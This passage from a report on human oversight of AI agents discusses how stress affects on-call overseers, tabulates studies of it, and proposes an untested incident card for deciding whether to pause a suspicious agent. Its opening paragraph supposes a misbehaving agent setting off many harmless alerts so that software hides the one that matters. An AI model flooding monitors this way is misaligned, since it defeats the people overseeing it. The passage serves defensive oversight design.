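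An AI company could use software to estimate an engineer's workload from open incidents, recent alerts and hours on duty. But the estimate would be low for an engineer who is terrified by a single alert. A misbehaving agent might also be able to set off dozens of harmless alerts, raising the estimate so much that the software hid the alert that mattered. Sending the extra alerts to a second person would be safer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers for a related reason, to protect their attention.

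### Which studies involved stress?

Only one of the main experiments on these tools compared people under high stress with people under less.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Did they induce stress? |
|---|---|---|
| Layman and Roden | Share of false alarms | No, and there was no time limit |
| Arriaga and colleagues | Access to checklists | Every team faced a simulated crisis, with no calm comparison |
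| LeBlanc and colleagues | Level of stress | Yes |
| Butler and colleagues | Type of emergency | They measured stress but did not vary it separately |
| Nursing study that AI Frontiers describes | Type and accuracy of AI help | None described |
| Research on the timing of AI advice that Hou and colleagues cite | Time before or after the advice | Time limits only |
| Abbas and colleagues | Access to an AI adviser, and workload | No |

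### An incident card

The card below illustrates how an on-call overseer could use these findings. Nobody has tested it. The example entries continue the earlier invented case, in which an agent repeatedly fails to log in.

| Line on the card | Example entry |
|---|---|
| What I can see | 03:05. A test agent has failed to log in to a server 40 times. |
| Two explanations that can't both be true | Someone approved this agent's access to the server, or nobody did. |
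| The clue that would separate them | The test team can show me an approval that names the server. |
| The clock | I pause the run at 03:10 unless I have seen that approval. |
| Who decides | I can pause the run alone. The duty manager and one other person must approve a restart. |

The first line is only for what the overseer has observed. Paramedics in LeBlanc's experiment communicated worse and remembered less under high stress, so a timestamped written note should help whoever joins the call next.

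Writing down two explanations is meant to prevent premature closure, which Keinan found in students under threat of shock. The overseer should do this before reading an AI assistant's explanation. Kersten, Zambon and colleagues (2023) provide some direct evidence that structure helps. They gave analysts at a commercial security centre a four-stage process for investigating alerts, and those who followed it were about 2.5 times as likely to reach an accurate assessment. But only ten analysts took part, and the process was longer than this card.

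On the third line, the overseer looks for evidence that could change the decision. Here that means an approval that names the server, because proof that the agent belongs to a test is not enough on its own. If no such evidence exists, the overseer should skip this line and pause the run at once.

The clock helps prevent decision inertia, which Alison, Power and colleagues observed when decisions had no deadline. If time runs out, the result is a pause, so the overseer doesn't have to rush to a conclusion. Five minutes fits the earlier example of calling the test team, but a company would need to work out its own time limit.

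The last line of the card establishes who has authority before anyone is frightened. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants oversaw an AI system that graded student tests, and they named a clear understanding of their role and responsibilities as one of their four main needs. Grading tests is not an emergency, so the confusion over who could disconnect the Deepwater Horizon is a stronger reason to include this line. The company should print the duty manager's name and phone number on the card at the start of each shift.
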